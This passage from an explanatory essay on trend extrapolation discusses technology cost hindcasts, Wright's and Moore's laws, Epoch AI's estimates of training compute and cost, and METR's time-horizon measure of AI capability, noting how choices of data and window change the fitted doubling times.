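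Their tests of longer windows support this. Forecast errors shrank as the window grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, about as much as they should if the underlying growth rate were constant. If growth rates had changed often, forecasts based on only the last few years would have done better. Fewer than a third of the series were long enough to test windows beyond 16. This result favours fitting a growth rate to the whole record over fitting it to a recent acceleration, although it is an average over many technologies, and some of them did change pace.

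Over longer horizons, costs tended to fall slightly less than forecast. Up to 11 years ahead, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Beyond 11 years, there was evidence that the forecasts systematically overestimated how much costs would fall, though it came from fewer technologies.

Long series also contribute far more forecasts than short ones. By the paper's counting rule, the 79-year record for American milk supplies about 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, or a fifth, while a 13-year record for a chemical supplies 28. The cost of milk fell by a steady 2% a year. To check whether the uneven counts distorted their results, Farmer and Lafond gave every technology equal weight and, separately, repeated the analysis many times with a random half of the technologies removed. Neither check changed the overall pattern.

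*Beyond S-curves* (2022) compared S-curve forecasts with those of a simple ARIMA model, from the family that includes the random walk with drift. Forecasters might choose an S-curve if they expect growth to slow. For most technologies the two methods had similar percentage errors, but for a minority of emerging technologies the S-curve's errors were about 100 times larger. This supports METR's decision not to fit an S-curve to its own data.

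### The series they left out

Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that improve, so they dropped the 13 series whose improvement was not statistically significant at the 10% level. These include crude oil, petrol, American maize, cane sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. Nuclear electricity clearly failed the test, with an estimated drift of +0.13, meaning that its cost rose by about 14% a year across 20 years of data.

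They applied this test to each whole series, including the years that the hindcasts then forecast, which someone working in 1970 could not have done. If a cost fell for ten years and then rose for ten, the series would probably fail the test and drop out of the sample, even though it is the kind of case the sceptic has in mind. The results therefore describe technologies that kept improving, and they may make extrapolation look safer than it would have seemed to a forecaster at the time.

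The surviving series are also not a random sample of technologies. Most are for chemicals, and many of those come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they stop before the oil shocks of the following years. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024) lists biased data selection, overfitting and ad hoc assumptions among the faults that have made energy forecasts unreliable.

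### A worked example

The transistor has one of the steepest cost declines in the sample, with a drift in log cost of −0.50 a year and a standard deviation of 0.24 for the yearly shocks. Over five years, the expected change in log cost is −2.5, so the median forecast is that cost falls by a factor of $e^{2.5}$, or about 12.2.

With $m = 5$ and $\tau = 5$, the error formula gives $2 \times (5 + 5) = 20$. The square root is 4.47, and multiplying by 0.24 gives a typical error of 1.07 in logarithms, or a factor of about 2.9. The forecast is therefore a twelvefold fall, give or take a factor of about three. The same calculation for other horizons, with a short record and a longer one, gives these figures:

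| Years ahead | Median fall in cost | Typical error, 5 yearly changes | Typical error, 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6x | 1.5x | 1.3x |
| 5 | 12x | 2.9x | 1.9x |
| 10 | 148x | 6.4x | 2.8x |
| 20 | 22,000x | 30x | 5.6x |

These figures assume independent shocks. Autocorrelation of 0.63 would raise the five-year error with the short record from about three to about four.

Transistor costs fell so quickly that a factor-of-three error in forecast cost equals only about two years of progress. Six annual prices would have been enough to forecast a twelvefold fall in cost five years ahead, with a typical timing error of two years. Primary aluminium is much harder to forecast. Its cost fell by 2% a year, with yearly shocks of 0.08. The five-year forecast is a 10% fall, but the typical error is a factor of 1.4, equal to 18 years of progress, so a forecaster could not be confident that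 the price would fall at all.

The size of the shocks therefore has to be judged against the speed of the trend. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that faster improvement came with larger shocks, with $K$ roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with costs falling about 57% a year and a $K$ of 0.83. AI training compute grows 4x a year, a drift of 1.39 in logarithms. That is faster than any technology in the sample, so the hindcasts can't show whether this relation holds at that speed.

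Farmer and Lafond also made a real forecast for solar modules, using 33 yearly changes, a drift of −0.10 and a $K$ of 0.15. They gave about a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Their median for 2023 works out at about $0.30 a watt in 2013 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual module cost in 2023 at about $0.26 a watt in 2020 dollars. The data sources differ, but the price evidently fell a little faster than the median forecast and stayed well inside the ten-year error range of about a factor of two either way.

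One successful forecast for a technology that the forecasters had picked as promising proves little by itself. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) have since applied related methods to the whole energy system in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, actual renewable costs have typically stayed within the 95% intervals of such forecasts.

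### Wright's law

Farmer and Lafond's method uses no information about inputs. The main alternative is the experience curve, or Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. It states that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If $Z$ is the total number of units ever made,

$$\ln p = \text{constant} + \omega \ln Z.$$

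The exponent $\omega$ is negative, and each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by $2^{\omega}$. If the cost falls 20% per doubling, $\omega$ is about −0.32. Wright's law is a functional law because time does not appear in the equation, so the forecaster has to supply an estimate of future production.

Moore's law, in the general sense of any exponential fall in cost over time, follows from Wright's law if production grows exponentially. Cumulative production then grows exponentially too, at the same rate $r$, so that $\ln Z = \ln Z_0 + rt$. Substituting this into Wright's law gives

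$$\ln p = \text{constant} + \omega r t.$$

This is a straight line in time with slope $\mu = \omega r$. Devendra Sahal pointed out the connection in 1979.

If a cost falls by 20% each time production doubles, and production doubles every two years, the cost is multiplied by $0.8^{1/2}$, or 0.894, each year. It falls by 10.6% a year and halves in about six years. If production doubles every four years, the yearly factor is $0.8^{1/4}$, so the cost falls by 5.4% a year and halves in about twelve years. As with the neural scaling law, the same relation gives different trends over time depending on how fast its input grows.

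A slowdown in production affects cost gradually, because $Z$ is the total ever produced. Suppose production has been doubling every two years and then stays at its current level. Past output equals about 2.4 years of current production, so the next doubling of $Z$ takes 2.4 years, and the two after that take 4.8 and 9.7 years. After ten years, the cost has fallen to 59% of its starting value, compared with 33% if production had kept growing. In the first two or three years, the two cost paths differ by little more than ordinary noise. A forecaster who watched only prices could easily miss the change at first, although it would be visible immediately in the production figures.

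### Why the data cannot separate the two laws

Nagy and colleagues tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies, each with at least ten years of cost and production data. Moore's law makes cost depend on time, and Wright's law makes it depend on cumulative production. Goddard's law uses annual production, on the theory that economies of scale lower costs. The other three were a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, a mixture of Wright's and Goddard's laws, and a mixture of Wright's and Moore's laws that the economist William Nordhaus had proposed. The researchers fitted each law to the data available at a given date and compared its forecasts with later costs.

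Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Moore's law did somewhat worse at long horizons, by a margin on the edge of statistical significance, and Goddard's law did worse at short horizons. These differences were small. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

Nagy and colleagues removed the mixture of Wright's and Moore's laws from their comparison because it performed so badly. It fitted past data well but then produced large, erratic errors, a sign of overfitting. When production grows steadily, the data contain almost no information for separating the effect of time from the effect of experience.

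Production grew steadily in nearly all of the 62 cases. When Nagy and colleagues measured $\mu$, $\omega$ and $r$ separately for each technology, the values agreed closely with Sahal's equation. They say that telling the two laws apart would require enough examples in which production did not grow exponentially, and that their database didn't contain enough of them. Economists have since looked for such examples in wartime production.

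In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparison on 51 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies. They related each year's change in cost to that year's change in cumulative production, so that shocks accumulated as in the random walk. Their Wright's law forecasts used the true future production figures, which no real forecaster has, but were only slightly more accurate than the Moore's law forecasts. In the great majority of cases, the two forecasts for a given year missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

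Their error formula shows why the extra information helped so little. Without autocorrelation, the expected squared error of a Wright's law forecast is

$$\sigma_\eta^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\cdot\frac{r_f^2}{\sigma_x^2 + r_p^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_\eta$ is the standard deviation of the yearly cost shocks, $r_p$ and $r_f$ are the average growth rates of cumulative production in the past and the future, and $\sigma_x$ measures how much the past rate fluctuated. If growth is perfectly steady, $\sigma_x$ is zero and $r_f$ equals $r_p$. The last fraction is then 1, and the error grows exactly as it does under Moore's law. Wright's law gains an advantage only if production growth has fluctuated enough to reveal how cost responds to it.

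Cumulative production rarely fluctuates much, because one good or bad year changes the total very little. Lafond and colleagues calculated that if production grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production has about 5% of the variance of the growth rate of production. The experience curve therefore tends to be smooth even for an industry with a turbulent history.

The formula also indicates that Wright's law forecasts become less accurate during a sudden expansion, which is when a forecaster would most want to use the law instead of a trend line. If future growth is twice as fast as past growth, $r_f^2$ is four times as large, and so is the part of the squared error that comes from not knowing $\omega$ exactly.

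Lafond and colleagues estimated that the cost of solar modules fell 23% with each doubling of cumulative production, which grew about 32% a year. If that growth continued, the logarithm of cost would fall by 0.1209 a year under Wright's law and 0.1213 under Moore's law, so the two forecasts are almost impossible to tell apart on a chart.

### Whether production causes the fall

Wright's law can fit the data even if production doesn't lower costs. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between cost and cumulative production is well established but causation is not. Causation can run the other way, because a cheaper product sells more. Research can also lower costs, whether or not production increases. They cite Christopher Magee and colleagues, who studied fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. This is evidence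 for Moore's law over Wright's, although patents are a different measure of experience from units made.

In the data used by Lafond and colleagues, American milk production grew by less than 1% a year while its measured cost fell by 2%. The fitted exponent implies that each doubling of cumulative production would cut the cost of milk by 83%, compared with 23% for solar modules. Lafond and colleagues attribute the high figure to the way they estimate production from before the records began. But dairy farming probably also improved for reasons that had little to do with how much milk was produced, and the equation has no separate term for such improvements.

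The difference between the laws matters most to someone who can change production. A government subsidy for solar panels would make them get cheaper faster if Wright's law is right and the relation is causal, but would not affect the rate if Moore's law is right. A forecaster who only wants to know the price in ten years, and expects production to keep growing as before, can use either law. Lafond and colleagues recommend Moore's law here because it is simpler and almost as accurate.

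The hindcasts show that forecasters could ignore the inputs to a technology and still predict its cost with errors of a known size. But production of nearly all these technologies was growing steadily, and Lafond and colleagues selected only those whose production grew. Most of the ignored inputs therefore hadn't changed course, so the hindcasts provide little evidence about how a trend behaves after its inputs stop growing.

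### When growth in production has to slow

Solar and wind power are approaching that situation. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if both kept growing at their present exponential rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. Growth must slow before then, and the two laws will start to give different forecasts. Moore's law gives a median cost for solar electricity in 2050 of about $8 per megawatt-hour, while Wright's law gives $12 to $15 under plausible scenarios for how much solar power the world will build. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast, and Baumgärtner and Farmer say that which method is best remains an open question.

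They also found that a trend can change slope even when production keeps growing at the same rate. The investment cost of a wind farm includes the turbine and other costs, such as foundations, installation and permits. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, while the other costs have not fallen over the long term. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that developers made wind power cheaper largely by using bigger turbines, which are harder to install.

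If the two parts start out equal, the total falls by 2% a year at first. After 20 years the turbine is the smaller part, and the total falls by only about 1.2% a year, although neither part's trend has changed. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never to fall much below $35. They expect no such floor for solar, because solar modules and the other costs of a solar farm have both fallen by about 12% a year. A forecaster who extended the total cost of wind power as a single exponential would miss the floor, but could find it by splitting the present cost into its parts, without any news about the industry's future.

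## Trends fitted to AI compute and cost

Farmer and Lafond worked from records of past prices, but AI companies often don't disclose how much computation they used to train a model. Anyone extrapolating the trend in training compute therefore has to estimate many of the past values first. Epoch AI has made such estimates for a database of more than 2,700 models.

### How Epoch AI builds a compute trend

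Estimates of training compute usually start from the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies xAI's Colossus as the largest known AI cluster in March 2025, with 200,000 chips that could together perform $2 \times 10^{20}$ operations a second. If a developer ran all of them for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, the run would take about $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. An outsider may know the number of chips but not the length of the run, and a run of 45 days would halve the estimate.

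Epoch AI fits its general trend to "notable" models. A model qualifies if its paper has more than 1,000 citations, or if it set a record on a well-known benchmark, has historical importance, or is widely used. For the frontier trend, Epoch AI keeps only models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

Epoch AI then regresses the logarithm of compute on the date:

$$\ln C_i = a + b\,t_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

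Here $C_i$ is the training compute of model $i$, $t_i$ is its publication date, and the yearly growth factor is $e^b$. Date is the only explanatory variable. Epoch AI fitted this model to 428 notable AI models published since 2010 and found that training compute grew 4.7x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, although the headline above that result gives 4.4x.

Individual models can fall far from the trend line even though the interval for its slope is narrow. Date explains only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. In June 2025 Google DeepMind published FGN, an earth-science model that took about $10^{22}$ FLOP, and a month later xAI released Grok 4, which took about 50,000 times as much.

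The choice of models and period changes the slope considerably. These results from Epoch AI use data up to May 2024, so they are now history, but they all come from the same database:

| Models | Start of period | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Top 10 by compute | 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
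| Top 10, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018 | 3.3x | 2.8x to 4.1x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Top 10 language models | Mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

Training compute for language models grew 9.5x a year because they started small and were catching up with the largest systems of other kinds. They caught up around the time of GPT-3 in 2020, and their growth then slowed to the general pace. A forecaster who extended the faster trend in 2019 would have overestimated later growth, because the catching up was about to end.

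DeepMind trained the AlphaGo systems to play the board game Go, using most of the compute to simulate games. The systems used so much compute for 2017 that including them makes earlier growth look faster and later growth look slower. Over five years, the difference between annual growth of 4.2x and 3.3x compounds to a factor of more than three.

Epoch AI also found strong evidence that frontier growth slowed sometime between late 2016 and mid-2019. It suggests that early experiments were small for the hardware then available, so researchers could scale up quickly on modest clusters of chips, which were themselves growing fast. Beyond about $10^{22}$ FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, and even with several years of later data it could not date the slowdown to within two years.

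As a check, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and projected the compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023. Growth of 4x a year gives $1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and 5x gives $3 \times 10^{25}$, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used $2 \times 10^{25}$. The growth rates came from data that included GPT-4, so this is not a true hindcast. Data from before June 2020 gave growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the frontier. Those rates put GPT-4 between $8 \times 10^{24}$ and $7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and Grok 4 between $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ and $6 \times 10^{27}$. Both models fall inside their ranges, but the top of the range is about nine times the bottom for GPT-4 and fifty times for Grok 4.

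### The latest growth rates

In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which it updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The other current rates are mostly slower:

| Quantity | Period | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5x | 4x to 6x |
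| Speed of leading clusters | 2019 to March 2025 | 2.5x | 2.4x to 2.7x |
| Power needs of leading clusters | 2019 to March 2025 | 2.0x | 1.6x to 2.2x |
| Hardware cost of leading clusters | 2019 to March 2025 | 1.9x | 1.8x to 2.1x |
| Largest single data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3x | – |
| All installed AI chips | Since 2022 | 3.3x | 2.7x to 4.1x |
| AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5x | – |

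Training compute can grow faster than cluster speed because developers also run the clusters for longer. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of company-owned clusters, measured at the fastest number format their chips support, grew 3.0x a year. Multiplying this by the 1.4x yearly growth in training time gives 4.2x, the rate Epoch AI had found for frontier models' training compute since 2018. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the data include about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

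Growth in the largest clusters has since sped up. Epoch AI found that the record computing capacity of a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months in the earlier data. By November 2026, Colossus 2 held the record, with capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If the record had grown 2.5x a year from 200,000 chips in March 2025, it would have reached about 900,000. The newer rate is based on nine record-setting values in less than two years, starting with the launch of Colossus 1, which was unusually large for its time.

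Growth in chip sales, by contrast, has slowed. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown 2.5x a year since. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and thinks they may reflect a lull between chip generations. Most of these figures are estimates, because the companies don't disclose exact sales for most chip types and periods (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*).

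A trend fitted to the total number of installed chips hides much of the slowdown in sales growth. Suppose companies install one unit of computing power in 2022 and six in 2023, and installations then grow 2.5x a year. The total in use grows 7x in 2023, 3.1x in 2024, 2.7x in 2025 and 2.6x in 2026. A forecaster who averages over the whole period gets 3.5x a year, a rate the total has not reached since 2023. Annual sales figures show the change immediately, as production figures did for Wright's law.

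### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each whole-numbered GPT model before 2025 used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed $10^{27}$ FLOP to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, very likely used less than that.

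The reason was a change in how developers train models. A model first learns to predict very large amounts of text (pre-training), and developers then train it further on chosen tasks (post-training). Most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found methods for training "reasoning models" that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Tripling pre-training compute costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training compute costs another $4 million.

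Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods also let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI could have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023.

OpenAI's total use of compute probably rose, although a forecaster who compared only its flagship models would have seen compute fall. The trend counts only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on all research compute, including experiments, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

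The frontier line did not break, because it follows the models trained with the most compute, which are not always the most capable. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Growth of 5x a year would have produced a 56-fold increase over that period. The largest runs Epoch AI had estimated by July 2025 were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, which imply growth of about 3.9x a year since GPT-4. Without xAI, the largest would have been GPT-4.5, and growth would have been only 2.7x a year. The line therefore stayed fairly smooth because one company kept building larger models after others had turned to cheaper methods.

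Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, fast enough to rise from a hundredth of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months. Tripling it would then cost about as much as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. A forecaster extending the past trend would have expected the same, but could not have explained from the trend alone why GPT-5 was an exception or how long the exception should last.

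### When the latest values are missing

OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 Astra by November 2026, but nobody outside the company can check that prediction properly without a compute estimate for the GPT-6 models. Other closed models of 2026 also lack compute estimates. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known training run. The data behind Epoch's trend since 2010 ends with a model from September 2025 and omits GPT-5.

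A forecaster who wants to extend the trend must therefore first estimate the size of the largest training run today. Starting from Grok 4 and growing at 5x a year, the largest run as of November 2026 should be about $4.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. The 90% interval for the growth rate gives a range of 3.2 to 5.4 times $10^{27}$. But that range assumes the trend has held since July 2025. If no developer has trained anything larger than Grok 4, the true figure is about one-ninth of the central estimate, and the published series does not rule this out.

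The gaps are also systematic. Companies at the frontier have commercial reasons to keep details of their training runs secret, while developers of open models tend to publish enough detail for an estimate. The last entries in the Epoch AI data include several open models trained with about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4. If such models make up a growing share of the sample, the fitted line for notable models will flatten even if the largest runs keep growing.

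Using the trend to fill gaps in the data can hide changes in the trend. When Pilz and colleagues didn't know the length of a training run, they estimated it from a regression on the lengths of other runs. This is reasonable for a few missing values, but if analysts did this for most recent models, the data would keep following the earlier trend even if companies had departed from it.

The inputs to training provide some independent evidence. A 90-day run on the whole of Colossus 2, at 40% of peak speed, would use about $4.7 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, so a run on the trend line is physically possible, though this doesn't show that anyone has made one. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company clusters consistently had ten times the speed that the largest training runs needed. Forecasters can use data-centre records to put an upper bound on a single-site run, which they can't get from the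 model series. When the latest value in that series is secret, surveying the inputs is part of estimating it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two rival countries could sustain an agreement to pause AI development, assuming that installed compute doubles every six months throughout. As compute grows, a country that secretly resumes development can catch up faster, which leaves the other less time to respond. In the main example, voluntary cooperation can be sustained for 18.9 months. Gan presents the growth rate as an assumption, and slower growth would lengthen that period, so anyone who quotes the figure without the assumption is relying on a compute trend they haven't examined.

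### What training costs

The cost of a training run depends on how much compute it takes and how much compute a dollar buys:

$$\text{growth in cost} = \frac{\text{growth in compute}}{\text{growth in compute per dollar}}.$$

Epoch AI currently estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year. With compute growing 5x a year, this implies that compute per dollar has grown about 1.43x a year, close to Epoch's separate estimate of 1.49x from chip sales.

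An older paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), found slower growth of 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. Over five years, growth of 2.4x a year multiplies the cost by 80, while 3.5x a year multiplies it by 525. The 2024 figures include energy but only the share of the hardware's cost that matches how much of its working life was used for the model, which gives $40 million for GPT-4. Buying a whole cluster costs much more, about $7 billion for Colossus, but purchase prices have grown by only 1.9x a year. Pilz and colleagues attribute the faster growth in training costs to longer training runs, which use up more of a cluster's life, and to rising staff costs.

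Chips improve unevenly, with long pauses that the average does not show. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by buyers' inflation-adjusted spending on them. This ratio hardly changed from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A trend fitted to the first 18 months would have shown almost no progress, while one fitted to the following period would have shown much more than 49% a year. The date of the next chip generation was public, but the regression does not include it.

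Performance also depends on the chips' workload. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate from November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6x. Agents depend heavily on memory and on communication between chips, which a count of arithmetic operations leaves out.

### Token and task prices

For users, the relevant cost is the price of running a finished model. Epoch AI estimated that the price per token for a model that reaches a fixed benchmark score fell by a median of 50x a year across its full data and 200x a year on data since January 2024. At those rates, a service that costs $10 today would cost 20 cents or 5 cents in a year. After two years, the forecasts would differ by a factor of 16.

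Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the price of running a whole benchmark at a given level of performance. That price fell by only 5x to 10x a year. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so the bill can fall more slowly than the price of each token. For a user who needs a finished job,

$$\text{price per completed task} = \frac{\text{price per token} \times \text{tokens per attempt}}{\text{success rate}}.$$

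If the price per token falls tenfold while a new model writes 20 times as many tokens per attempt and succeeds equally often, the price of a completed task doubles. If instead the old model succeeded on one attempt in ten and the new one always succeeds, the price falls by four-fifths. Zhu (2026) found that the price per completed task can trend up or down depending on the period measured. A period that begins just before reasoning models spread includes the jump in tokens per attempt, while a later one may include mostly falling token prices.

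These prices also reflect competition, since a company can cut its price by accepting a smaller profit, though not indefinitely. To limit this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which many firms can sell. They then divided out the falling cost of hardware, and they attribute the remaining improvement of about 3x a year to better algorithms.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers need less compute to reach the same performance. Published estimates of the yearly improvement run from about 3x to about 60x. Over two years, these rates would compound to about 9x and 3,600x.

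Part of this range comes from differences in which training runs analysts count. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a small one, and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's training compute should then include the large model's. Suppose a company trains a large model with $10^{26}$ FLOP and uses its output to train a small model, equally good at some task, with $2 \times 10^{24}$. An analyst who counts only the second run finds that efficiency has improved fiftyfold, while one who counts both finds that no compute has been saved yet. The fiftyfold figure is useful for forecasting how soon other uses of the small model will become cheap, but not for forecasting how much compute the next advance at the frontier will take.

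The measured growth rate depends on the period the data cover, because some improvements happen only once. Epoch AI's tenfold saving from reasoning methods is a one-time gain if later methods do not repeat it. If efficiency otherwise improves by 3x a year, an analyst with one year of data that includes the change will measure 30x a year, one with two years 9.5x, and one with four years 5.3x. All three measurements are correct, but the rate in years without such a change is 3x. Epoch AI also warns that the size of the saving depends on the benchmark and that its estimate rests on limited data.

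### Conditions outside the regressions

A regression on date captures inputs only through their effect on past values. Epoch AI has estimated some of these inputs separately by splitting compute growth into number of chips, chip speed and training time. Its estimates of the slope and of each part's share were similar whether it used the top 5, 10 or 15 models, although the number of chips appeared to matter more in the top 5. Surrounding conditions are harder to include because they can change for years without affecting the trend line.

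Finance is a current example. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of the money for the data centres comes from larger companies. A June 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors to keep spending at the same rate. A chart of their spending would not show that further growth had come to depend more on lenders and shareholders.

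## Trends fitted to AI capability

Capability has no natural unit, unlike training compute, which forecasters count in arithmetic operations. Analysts therefore have to build a scale before they can fit a trend, and a change in that scale can look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR bases its scale on how long tasks take people. Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing share trades takes eight hours. Professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers had no usable times for 21 tasks, so they estimated the lengths of those themselves.

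METR counts only successful attempts, so it probably underestimates how long the longest tasks take. On many of these tasks, fewer than half the people who tried succeeded, and the others might have needed more time.

Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits its success curve to the passes and failures. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. On the fitted curve, the model's chance of success is 88% on a 12-minute task and 12% on a 20-hour one.

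The last step is the regression that Epoch AI uses for compute, with the time horizon in place of FLOP. Its slope gave the doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval by repeating the whole analysis 10,000 times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts.

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of this line more than the horizon of any single model. If the one-hour tasks in the suite happen to be easy, every model looks better than it should, and the line shifts up without changing slope. But the slope does change when the error depends on task length. Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems for which annotators had estimated the human times. They found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. When they timed people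 on four of the problems that annotators had put at under 15 minutes, the problems took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had underestimated how long the easy problems take, which made weak models look weaker than they were and progress look faster.

### Three windows, three doubling times

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its task suite, removed 15 and revised 53. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three periods on both the old and new tasks. The last two columns of this table extrapolate from the doubling times on the new tasks, starting from the 12-hour time horizon METR gives for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours.

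| Data since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth a year, new tasks | Wait from 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x | 24 months |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x | 16 months |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x | 11 months |

The trend reaches tasks that take a working month in January 2027, June 2027 or February 2028, depending on how far back the fitted data goes. All three dates start from the same model, so they differ only because of that choice. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of technology costs, longer records gave better forecasts, which would support using the 196-day doubling time. But a long record helps only if the growth rate has been constant, and the three fits suggest that it has not.

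Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the new tasks, which cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. The estimated doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old values for the three oldest models instead of retesting them.

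Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 new tasks. METR assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relation from the data. They found that each doubling adds a roughly constant amount of difficulty, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises. A system therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people doing 5- to 15-minute tasks and noticed that they spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit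 an answer, which may explain why difficulty rises so little in this range.

The statistical model that Nguyen and Fithian used gives each system an ability score that does not depend on task length in minutes. After they rescaled these scores, they matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart therefore seems to record ability well, though its time labels are unreliable in the middle of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why tasks longer than today's should keep to the straight line. If difficulty rises steeply between day-long and month-long tasks, ability could keep improving at its usual pace while systems reached the one-month horizon years late.

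### How firm is the starting value?

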